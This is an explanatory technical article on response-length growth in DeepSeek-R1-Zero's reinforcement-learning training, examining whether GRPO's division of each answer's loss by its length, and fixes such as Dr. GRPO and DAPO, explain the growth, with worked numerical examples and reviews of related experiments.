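# Response-length growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the GRPO length-bias critique

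## What DeepSeek measured and how it read the result

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it by giving an existing model tens of thousands of questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, checking the final answers automatically, and adjusting the model to make answers like the right ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model became far better at competition mathematics. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek concluded that the model had learned to think for longer. Two months later, Zichen Liu and colleagues at Sea AI Lab argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the training formula itself accounts for part of such growth. The cause matters in practice because every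 token takes computing time, which may be worth spending on tokens that help solve a problem but not on tokens added by a quirk of the formula.

### Rewards and advantages

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each according to probabilities it computes from all the preceding tokens. Response length is the number of tokens in the whole answer, including its reasoning.

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own base model, which had learned only to continue text. The model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers usually train a base model next to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek skipped that stage, on the hypothesis that human examples might narrow what the model tries, and went straight to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Researchers now call this recipe R1-Zero-like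 training.

DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then its final answer, each between its own tags. In its report on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says it deliberately asked for nothing more specific, such as reflection or a particular method, because it wanted to see what the model would develop unprompted. A maths answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and code had to pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, was given for keeping the reasoning between its tags. Neither reward depended on the length of the response.

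To turn these rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older method that GRPO simplifies, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a half-written answer will turn out. GRPO does without that network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the group supplies the yardstick. Each answer gets an advantage:

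advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose a group has four answers, all in the right format, so that only correctness separates them:

| Right answers in the group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
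|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A right answer therefore has a large effect on training when the model usually gets the question wrong, as does a wrong answer when it usually gets the question right. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, none differs from the mean, so the group gives no signal about correctness.

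Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces a false step in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem. GRPO limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and a small penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

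### The run and its two curves

Guo, Yang and colleagues give the fullest account of the settings in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report published in Nature in September 2025. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of 512 answers. The run lasted 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors.

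DeepSeek tracked the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. It sampled 16 answers to each problem and averaged the results. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though in the first version of the report, from January 2025, the final figure was 71.0%. Accuracy rose fastest at the beginning. On the January graph, it was roughly 45% after 2,000 steps, 55% after 4,000 and 67% after 8,000.

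DeepSeek published response length as a graph, and the text beside it gives only a range, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. In the January version, length grows at a fairly even rate and flattens little in the later steps, while gains in AIME accuracy slow down.

The accuracy and length curves can be compared only loosely because they cover different questions. DeepSeek measured accuracy on AIME but averaged length over the training questions, which include mathematics, code, multiple-choice science and logic puzzles. The length average also combines right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the answers that grew longer were the correct ones, and much of the later argument depends on whether they were.

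### The jump at step 8,200

DeepSeek limited each answer the model wrote in training to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 tokens afterwards. Guo and colleagues report that performance and response length both made "a substantial jump" at that point, and attribute the jump to the new limit.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, explains why the limit matters. An answer that reaches the limit is cut off before it gives a final result to check, so it earns zero even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. GRPO then gives it a negative advantage if other answers in the group succeeded, which discourages very long answers. Doubling the limit removes this penalty for answers that can finish within the new limit.

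Raising the limit also increases the average response length immediately, before the model has learned anything new, because answers that were cut off at 32,768 tokens can now continue. In a hypothetical case where one answer in twenty had been hitting the limit and would otherwise have run to 50,000 tokens, the average would rise by about 860 tokens. Accuracy can jump too, because some of those answers now reach a result.

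Other developers have raised the limit in planned stages. DeepScaleR, one of the projects in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, went from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 24,000, and performance improved each time.

This conflicts with DeepSeek's own description of the curve. Guo and colleagues write that the steady increase in thinking time was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", and the January 2025 version makes the same claim in slightly different words. But the new length limit, which the Nature article describes in its methods section, is an external modification. The claim does not hold for the jump, though it may still hold for the first 8,200 steps, when answers lengthened under an unchanged limit.

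The January version does not mention the change of limit, so its readers could not have noticed the conflict. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company responded to peer reviewers by clarifying technical details and reducing its anthropomorphic descriptions of the model. The change of limit may also explain part of the difference between the two final AIME scores, if the 71.0% score predates it.

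### What filled the extra tokens

DeepSeek supports its reading mainly with the content of the longer answers. Three experts listed ten words that suggest reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start of the problem.

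The overall count is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer answers contain more of almost every word, and "but" and "however" are common in any prose. If answers grew tenfold while the reflective words grew sevenfold, those words became rarer per thousand tokens, and a range of "hundreds to thousands" is consistent with that. "Wait" is better evidence, since it went from almost never appearing to appearing often, a larger increase than growth in length could plausibly explain. The timing complicates this evidence, though, because the spikes begin close to the step at which DeepSeek doubled the limit.

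A count of words also does not show that the reflection helped. Liu and colleagues sampled R1-Zero eight times per question and compared the accuracy of answers with and without self-reflection, meaning passages in which the model checks its reasoning, expresses doubt about it or restarts it. In nearly half of the cases, the reflective answers were no more accurate. They allow that reflection might still help during training by widening the range of things the model tries.

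Results on MATH, a set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, also give some support to DeepSeek's interpretation. Accuracy on the three easiest grades soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90% over the run. This is roughly consistent with the model learning to work through problems that need many steps, although the easier problems had little room left for improvement.

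### Longer answers that did not help

Longer answers alone did not improve accuracy, as DeepSeek's failed attempts with smaller models show most clearly. Before the R1-Zero run, it tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that neither made meaningful progress on AIME, even though their answers grew longer. The models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the long chains of thought to reason more accurately. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it advises other researchers to start with a large enough base model.

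Size can't be the only condition, because DeepSeek also succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, for about 10,000 updates. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-trained version of Qwen2-Math-7B. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so it could not have learned from the output of such models.

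DeepSeek presents the failures as a lesson about base models, but they also bear on the length question, and not entirely in DeepSeek's favour. In those runs, answers grew longer under reinforcement learning with no gain on AIME, so progress on hard problems can't explain the growth. If the training questions were easier than AIME, longer answers could have earned more reward in training without helping on the harder test. But the same pattern would also appear if something in the training method lengthened answers regardless of their quality.

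### Two readings

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes one way a training method can affect response length. PPO and GRPO both penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, but they apply the penalty differently. PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, so a long answer accumulates more of it than a short one, and DeepSeek suggests that this may keep answers from growing. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If DeepSeek is right about PPO, some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses depended on the choice of GRPO, which lacks this restraint on length.

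DeepSeek interprets the curve as showing that answers lengthen because longer reasoning earns more reward. In this account, the model writes answers of various lengths, the longer ones reach the right result more often, and training makes answers like them more common. Liu and colleagues propose that the training formula lengthens answers whether or not the extra tokens help. They attribute the effect to dividing each answer's loss by its length, a step that does not appear in the formula DeepSeek printed for R1-Zero. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run, in which case the dispute is about how much of the growth each one causes.

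## The length-normalization argument and the Dr. GRPO fix

### Where length enters the formula

The division that Liu and colleagues object to dates from the paper that introduced GRPO, about a year before R1-Zero. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, wrote the objective, the quantity that training tries to increase, as an average over questions of:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β KL }

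Here G is the number of answers in the group, oᵢ is one of those answers, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio rᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives token t divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer. The "min" and "clip" remove any gain from moving that ratio more than ε from 1, and the last term penalizes drift from the reference model. The inner sum runs over an answer's tokens, and the factor 1/|oᵢ| turns it into a mean.

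Right after the model generates its answers, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. If we ignore the drift penalty and the factor 1/G shared by all answers, an update then weights each token in answer i by Aᵢ/|oᵢ|. These weights sum to Aᵢ over the whole answer, regardless of its length. Two answers with the same advantage therefore get the same total weight, but each token in the longer answer gets a smaller share of it.

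The spread could not matter as much in 2024, when Shao and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero's first limit was 32,768 tokens.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* builds its case on this fraction:

1. GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length.
2. Each token of a long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short wrong one, and each token of a short right answer receives a larger reward than each token of a long right one.
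3. Training therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones, and short answers among the right ones.
4. Growth in response length during training may therefore be partly an artifact of the formula.

The formula DeepSeek published for R1-Zero doesn't divide by length, so applying the argument to R1-Zero assumes that the code for that run still did.

When two answers have the same advantage, length normalization gives each token in the shorter one more weight. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter review from spring 2025, compares two correct answers, one of 10 tokens and one of 1,000. Each token in the short answer gets 100 times the weight of a token in the long one. This includes the special token that ends the answer, so training reinforces stopping early much more strongly than stopping late.

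The arithmetic alone does not show that answers will get longer overall. GRPO gives every wrong answer in a mixed group a negative advantage, however long it is, but dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of the longer ones. Among right answers, the same division favours shorter ones. These have opposite effects on length, and which is stronger depends on the answers in the group.

### One group, worked through

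Suppose a model has only four possible answers to a question. Each answer has an adjustable score, and the scores determine the probabilities, which all start at 25%. Two answers are right and have 400 tokens each. The other two are wrong, one with 200 tokens and one with 800. If the group contains each answer once, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

GRPO's per-token weights are then +0.0025 for each right answer, −0.005 for the short wrong answer and −0.00125 for the long wrong answer. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, an answer's probability rises or falls according to how far its weight is above or below the average of the four, which is −0.0003125. Each right answer is 0.0028125 above that average, the short wrong answer is 0.0046875 below it and the long wrong answer is 0.0009375 below it, a ratio of 3 to 5 to 1.

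With a constant divisor, all four weights are the same size and average zero, so every answer moves by the same amount. The table shows a small update under each rule, scaled so that each right answer gains three percentage points:

| Answer | Tokens | GRPO's weight per token | Change under GRPO | Change with a constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | +0.0025 | +3 points | +3 points |
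| Right | 400 | +0.0025 | +3 points | +3 points |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.005 | −5 points | −3 points |
| Wrong | 800 | −0.00125 | −1 point | −3 points |
| Average length, from 450 tokens | | | rises to 456 | falls to 444 |

Both rules raise the probability of a correct answer by the same amount. GRPO takes most of this probability from the short wrong answer, so the average length of wrong answers rises from 500 tokens to about 527. With the constant divisor, it stays at 500. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern, and in this example it is strong enough to lengthen answers overall. If the short wrong answer had only 100 tokens, the long wrong answer would gain probability, because its weight would be above the average of the four answers.

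The result changes if one right answer and one wrong answer have 200 tokens each, and the other right and wrong answers have 800 each. GRPO then gives the 200-token and 800-token right answers weights of +0.005 and +0.00125, and the corresponding wrong answers −0.005 and −0.00125. Their effects on length cancel, so the average length stays at 500 tokens.

Both results reverse if the labels in the original group are swapped, making the 400-token answers wrong and the 200- and 800-token answers right. GRPO then shortens the average answer to 444 tokens, while the constant divisor lengthens it to 456.

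In this small model, GRPO lengthens answers when the average of 1/length is higher among the wrong answers than among the right ones. This tends to happen when some of the wrong answers are very short, such as quick bad guesses. If every wrong answer is longer than every right one, GRPO shortens answers too.

With a constant divisor, answers lengthen when the correct ones have a greater arithmetic mean length than the incorrect ones. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps, derives the same condition from the probability of ending an answer at each position. It presents the result as a property of GRPO, but its derivation gives every token the answer's full advantage, so the result describes the version without division by length.

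A real model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a penalty on one short wrong answer can also make other short answers less likely. The example shows whether the formula favors longer or shorter answers in a given group, but not how much response length will change over a training run.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes the opposite effect in a vision model whose answers list the objects in an image. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing by length gave their tokens extra weight, which pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

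The evidence on how length and correctness are related in R1-Zero is indirect. On 500 MATH questions, Liu and colleagues found that its wrong answers averaged about 8,200 characters and its right ones about 5,000. The base model's wrong answers were also longer before any reinforcement learning, averaging about 1,040 characters compared with 620 for right ones. The researchers suspect that hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so these averages don't show whether it pushed R1-Zero toward longer or shorter answers.

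### Deriving Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), comes from working out which update raises the expected reward. They start from the gradient of that reward, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise it fastest. A standard identity gives it as:

gradient of expected reward = average of [ reward × gradient of log P(answer) ]

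The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(answer) = Σₜ log P(token t, given everything before it)

The reward therefore multiplies a sum over tokens. Nothing in the derivation turns that sum into a mean.

The remaining step is to subtract a baseline from the reward, so that answers count as better or worse than some standard. This reduces noise without changing the average gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the token in question. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, so any change that raises some of them lowers others by the same total, and a baseline applied equally to all of them cancels out. With the group's mean reward as the baseline, each token's weight is simply:

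reward of the answer − mean reward of the group

The group mean depends slightly on the answer because it includes that answer's own reward. Liu and colleagues show that this is harmless. Multiplying the weight by G/(G − 1) is equivalent to comparing each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others. This factor is the same for every answer, so the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, can absorb it. For R1-Zero's groups of 16, the factor is 16/15.

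Dr. GRPO therefore removes 1/|oᵢ|. It also removes the division by the rewards' standard deviation, which does not follow from the derivation and, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows, gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest questions. In code, the length correction means dividing by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write, instead of the answer's token count. The choice of constant changes only the size of the updates.

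### Three divisors

Four days before Liu and colleagues' paper, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University had published a different correction. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that adds up the token terms of all the answers in a group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. According to the paper, dividing by each answer's own length makes it harder for the model to learn from good long answers. It also penalizes gibberish and repetition in bad long answers too weakly, which leads to an "unhealthy increase" in response length. The system still divides by the standard deviation.

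In the worked example, the group has 1,800 tokens in total. DAPO divides all four answers' terms by that total, so it moves the probabilities exactly as dividing by a constant would. But if another question's answers total 18,000 tokens, DAPO gives each of their tokens a tenth of the weight it gives tokens in the worked example, while Dr. GRPO weights the tokens of both questions equally.

| Divisor | Method | Weight of a token within one question | Weight of a token across questions |
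|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's own length | GRPO | Higher in shorter answers | Higher in shorter answers |
| Total tokens in the group | DAPO | Same in every answer | Higher where the group's answers are short overall |
| A constant | Dr. GRPO | Same in every answer | Same for every question |

The table compares the effect of the divisor alone and leaves out differences in advantage.

Interconnects prefers DAPO's divisor because it is a milder change than removing length normalization altogether. It also gives a reason for GRPO's original choice to average within each answer. When training includes a drift penalty, this averaging stops one very unusual token from affecting the weight of every other token in the batch.

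Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize both corrections in *Balanced Aggregation*. If every token counts equally, the right answers have more influence on the update when they are longer than the wrong ones, and vice versa. In the worked example, the wrong answers supply 1,000 of the 1,800 tokens, or 56%, although they are only half the answers. GRPO's division by each answer's length removes that imbalance but gives long answers less weight per token. Zeng, Huang and colleagues instead average over tokens separately for the right and wrong answers, then weight each average by the number of answers it covers. They treat DAPO and Dr. GRPO as a single method, which is accurate within one question but hides how the two differ between questions.

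### The same division in PPO code

Answers also grew longer in attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with PPO, which is an obvious objection to blaming GRPO for the growth. In response, Liu and colleagues examined the PPO loss in five open-source projects: the training libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and the reproductions SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided by response length, although the PPO objective as they write it does not. Growth in the two reproductions therefore cannot show that length normalization is harmless.

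Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried over the habit of dividing by length from pretraining, where text is packed into blocks of a fixed length and the division is harmless because the divisor is constant. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same code weights a token differently depending on the length of its answer.

Whether this counts as a mistake depends partly on which version of PPO one takes as the standard. In 2024, Shao and colleagues had already written the PPO objective itself with the factor 1/|o|. Interconnects calls averaging within each answer standard practice from a time when developers cared about reward and gave little thought to answer length. Zeng and colleagues report that verl now averages over all tokens by default.

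### What "unbiased" covers

Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO unbiased, which in the statistical sense means that its average update points along the gradient of expected reward. The derivation supports this for the first update after the model generates its answers. Dr. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, however, which can change the direction of any later updates made from the same answers.

Length can still influence training, and answers can still grow, when the gradient estimate is unbiased. If longer answers to a question are right more often, the true gradient favours them and Dr. GRPO follows it. An unbiased estimate can also be noisy, because it is right on average while any single estimate may be far off. He, Luo and colleagues point out in *ΔL Normalization* that large differences in response length make gradient estimates vary widely and training unstable.

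Zeng and colleagues use "bias" in another sense. They call it a bias when the lengths of right and wrong answers shift the balance between the two groups, which can happen even when the average update is the true gradient. They also call GRPO's equal weighting of answers a bias, because it underweights long ones.

Fei Ding and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (July 2026) that no weighting based on length can both give every answer equal influence, whatever its length, and produce the true gradient. The conflict appears in the worked example. The true gradient requires the same multiplier on every token, so an 800-token answer contributes four times as many terms as a 200-token one. Equalizing their influence means dividing by length, which makes the multipliers unequal. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions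 for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, notes that Ding and colleagues' analysis rests on explicit assumptions about realizability, meaning what the model can represent.

A biased update can still be useful. In the worked example, GRPO's update raised accuracy as much as the constant divisor did. Schwab asks when a length-normalized update would instead make the model succeed less often. The setting differs somewhat from GRPO: the model gives one answer to each request, the baseline is the average reward across a batch of requests, each request has a finite set of possible outcomes, and there is no division by the standard deviation.

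If all successes have one length and all failures another, a small enough step along the average length-normalized update always raises expected success. Trouble requires differences in length among the successes or among the failures. Schwab's example has three outcomes, each with its own adjustable score:

| Outcome | Starting probability | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10% | 100 |
| Short success | 10% | 1 |
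| Long success | 80% | 100 |

Dividing by length gives each step of the short success 100 times the weight of a step in the long one. The update sharply raises the short success's score and lowers the scores of the long success and the failure. The long success's score falls more than the failure's, so the failure's probability goes up, and the short success gains probability mainly at the expense of the long one.

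Schwab derives an exact threshold for this reversal. Write x, y and z for the probabilities of failure, short success and long success, and let

A = (1 − x)² + y² + z²

Q = y + x(1 − x) − y² − z²

The average update lowers expected success exactly when Q is negative and the long outcomes are more than 1 + A/(−yQ) times as long as the short success. With the probabilities in the table, A is 1.46 and Q is −0.46, so the threshold is about 32.7. The actual ratio is 100, so the average update lowers expected success.

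Such reversals need very unequal lengths. Schwab checked 1,176 combinations of the three probabilities and found no reversals when the long outcomes were 10 times as long as the short success, three at 20 times, and 156 (13%) at 100 times. The combinations come from an artificial grid, so these counts do not estimate how often reversals occur in real training.

Schwab also simulated longer training on a small decision process with nine adjustable parameters. Both methods started with an expected reward of 0.855. After 512 attempts, the length-normalized method had lost 0.004 on average, while the unnormalized one had gained 0.021. After 8,192 attempts, the normalized method was ahead, at 0.971 to 0.955. The same reversal occurred when Schwab halved or doubled the update size. The normalized method probably recovered because dividing by length strongly favours short successes, and the shortest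 path in this process always earns the full reward.

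## How much of the growth does length normalization explain?

The formula shows the direction of length normalization's effect within a single group of answers, but only training runs can show how much it lengthens answers over time. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs on models hundreds of times smaller than R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth late in training but not at the start, so GRPO's formula explains only some of the growth in those models. How much of R1-Zero's growth it explains is unknown.

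### GRPO against Dr. GRPO

In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters, separately with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Both runs used questions from MATH, R1-Zero's prompt, and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Neither run had a penalty for drifting from a reference model. They tested both trained models on five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME 2024.

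At first, reward and response length rose together in both the GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs, as they had in R1-Zero. Once reward gains slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's grew far less. On the test problems, the two had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Liu and colleagues plot the lengths but give no number for how much of the growth disappeared.

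Something other than length normalization must explain the growth that appears under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The obvious candidate is DeepSeek's explanation that longer reasoning received more reward. That explanation doesn't fit the later growth under GRPO well, because reward increased little with the extra tokens and Dr. GRPO did about as well without them.

The same difference appeared with Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta. Under GRPO, length and accuracy rose together, while Dr. GRPO held the length down. Liu and colleagues warn that the GRPO curve alone could mislead readers into thinking that Llama models learn long chains of thought after extra training on mathematical text.

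Neither comparison isolates length normalization, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.24 when one is right and 0.50 when eight are, so dividing by it roughly doubles the weight of the harder question relative to the easier one. If harder questions lead to longer answers, removing this extra weight may also change how fast answers grow.

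*Balanced Aggregation* comes closest to separating the two terms. Its experiments keep the division by the standard deviation and change only how training averages over tokens. The table compares dividing by each answer's length, as in GRPO, with dividing by the group's total tokens, as in DAPO. It shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent, at the best point in training and at the end.

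| Model and training questions | Best, own length | Best, group total | End, own length | End, group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 | 48.8 | 44.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 | 35.4 | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 | 48.4 | 46.1 | 43.5 |

Dividing by the group total gave the higher peak in three of the four settings, but dividing by each answer's own length gave the better final result in three of the four. Removing length normalization therefore does not reliably improve accuracy. The table does not show how fast answers grew, which is the question for R1-Zero.

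In the experiments, wrong answers were longer than right ones during training. If that also held within individual questions, dividing by the group total would have pushed toward shorter answers. A similar gap could explain why Dr. GRPO, which has the same effect within a question, restrained growth in Liu and colleagues' runs.

### From small models to R1-Zero

Liu and colleagues did not retrain R1-Zero. Their closest evidence is the comparison of its answers with DeepSeek-V3-Base's on 500 MATH questions. The average lengths, in characters, were:

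| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones before training and 1.65 times as long after it. These figures are hard to reconcile with length normalization driving the growth, because its bias favours brevity in correct answers and so should have made wrong answers longer relative to correct ones.

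The table is not decisive, though. The model generates each answer without information about whether it will turn out right, and it uses the same parameters for right and wrong answers. Training that favors longer wrong answers could therefore lengthen right ones too.

The groups also contain different questions before and after training. R1-Zero solved most of the problems that V3-Base had got wrong, which probably moved harder questions, with longer answers, into the correct group and left only the hardest in the incorrect group. This can raise both groups' averages even if no answer gets longer, but it can't explain most of the growth here. In the table, V3-Base's answers averaged at most 1,039 characters in either group and R1-Zero's at least 4,965, so the overall average grew at least about 4.8-fold, regardless of the share of correct answers.

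That calculation covers only answers that finished. Liu and colleagues left out those that hit the length limit because nobody can tell which group they would have belonged to. If V3-Base often failed to stop, as base models tend to, its true average length was higher than calculated and the growth was smaller.

There is also some doubt about whether R1-Zero's training divided by length at all. The objective that Guo and colleagues print for R1-Zero does not, and it has a single probability ratio for the whole answer where *DeepSeekMath* has one for every token:

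(1/G) Σᵢ { min[ Rᵢ Aᵢ , clip(Rᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β KL }

Rᵢ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The first update under this formula gives every token in an answer the full advantage, so it handles length the same way Dr. GRPO does.

The printed formula, however, would be awkward to use literally. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so if each of 5,000 tokens became just 0.1% more likely, the answer's ratio would rise to about 148. Clipping would then stop the answer from contributing. In a related run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeepSeek split each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 updates, so most updates came after the ratios had begun to change. DeepSeek may have printed a shorthand for the per-token version.

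DeepSeek released the model's weights, code for running it and a data sample, but not the training code, so the release doesn't show whether the loss was normalized by answer length. The supplement describes how the training system packed answers into chunks of fixed length to save computing time. That description fits either averaging the loss over each chunk, which would divide by a constant, or averaging over each answer first, which would bring back the length bias.

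*Balanced Aggregation* lists DeepSeek's later report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) among the works showing that dividing by the standard deviation can bias training. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and length normalization, but they are separate terms, so the finding does not show how R1-Zero's loss treated length.

### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's reading is appealing partly because it suggests that the model discovered self-reflection during training and needed longer responses to use it. Within weeks of R1-Zero's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab looked for the same behaviour in base models, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), they gave 500 MATH questions to base models from several families, sampled eight answers per question at each of ten levels of randomness, and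 searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again".

They found such phrases in the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math models, most often in Qwen2.5, but none in Llama-3.1-8B. They did not count "wait" because it can appear without any real reflection, although its late appearance is DeepSeek's best evidence from word counts.

The pilot study did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero, so in March Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt. They identified self-reflection by combining a keyword search with a second language model's judgement of each answer, to reduce false positives. V3-Base already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including one answer that broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, so training had made an existing behavior more common.

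The habit may have come from the pretraining data. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek say the company trained V3-Base on a large amount of mathematical and code-related text, with many examples of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately.

Growth in length does not always come with more reflection. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. Answers grew longer in every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used GPT-4o to look for backtracking, verification, splitting a problem into subgoals and working through cases, because they had found that keywords track such behaviour only weakly.

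The results varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these behaviours from the start, and training hardly changed how often they appeared, even as answers lengthened. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%. Mistral-7B-v0.1 often ran into the length limit while writing gibberish in mixed languages, so its length curve is weak evidence about reasoning.

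Mistral-Small-24B is the strongest evidence here for DeepSeek's reading, because new behaviour appeared as answers grew and average accuracy rose from 27.6% to 49.6%. That reading could also hold for R1-Zero, even though V3-Base already showed reflection, because training can make a rare behaviour common when it earns reward.

### Other causes of longer answers

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree that training lengthens wrong answers but reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They object that a longer answer increases both the number of terms in the sum and the divisor. This is true of the answer's total weight, but the length-bias argument is about the weight of each token.

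Their alternative explanation for GRPO is based on the token that ends an answer. If the answer was wrong, its advantage is negative and training makes stopping at that point less likely, with or without length normalization. They conclude that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer answers. But training also lowers the probability of every earlier token in a wrong answer, each of which continued the answer instead of ending it. The net effect on length depends on all of these tokens, so it can't be determined from the last one alone.

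For PPO, they derive how the average loss varies with an answer's length T:

average loss ≈ −R / [T (1 − λ)]

R is the final reward minus the value the second network predicted just before the end. The setting λ controls how far back along the answer the final reward reaches, and developers often use 0.95. For a wrong answer, R is negative, so the loss is positive and halves when the answer doubles in length. Fatemi and colleagues take this to mean that PPO favours long wrong answers and short right ones. However, the 1/T arises because their derivation starts by averaging the loss over the answer's tokens, the same division Liu and colleagues found in PPO code. Summing over the tokens instead would remove the 1/T.

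They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, and answers grew longer as the loss fell. Since the model never succeeded, success can't have caused this growth. The falling loss is weaker evidence about the cause, because under their formula the loss shrinks whenever answers lengthen, whatever the reason.

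The result does not apply directly to R1-Zero, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer fails equally. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on unsolvable problems, the shortest answers became much shorter, which they attribute to the drift penalty.

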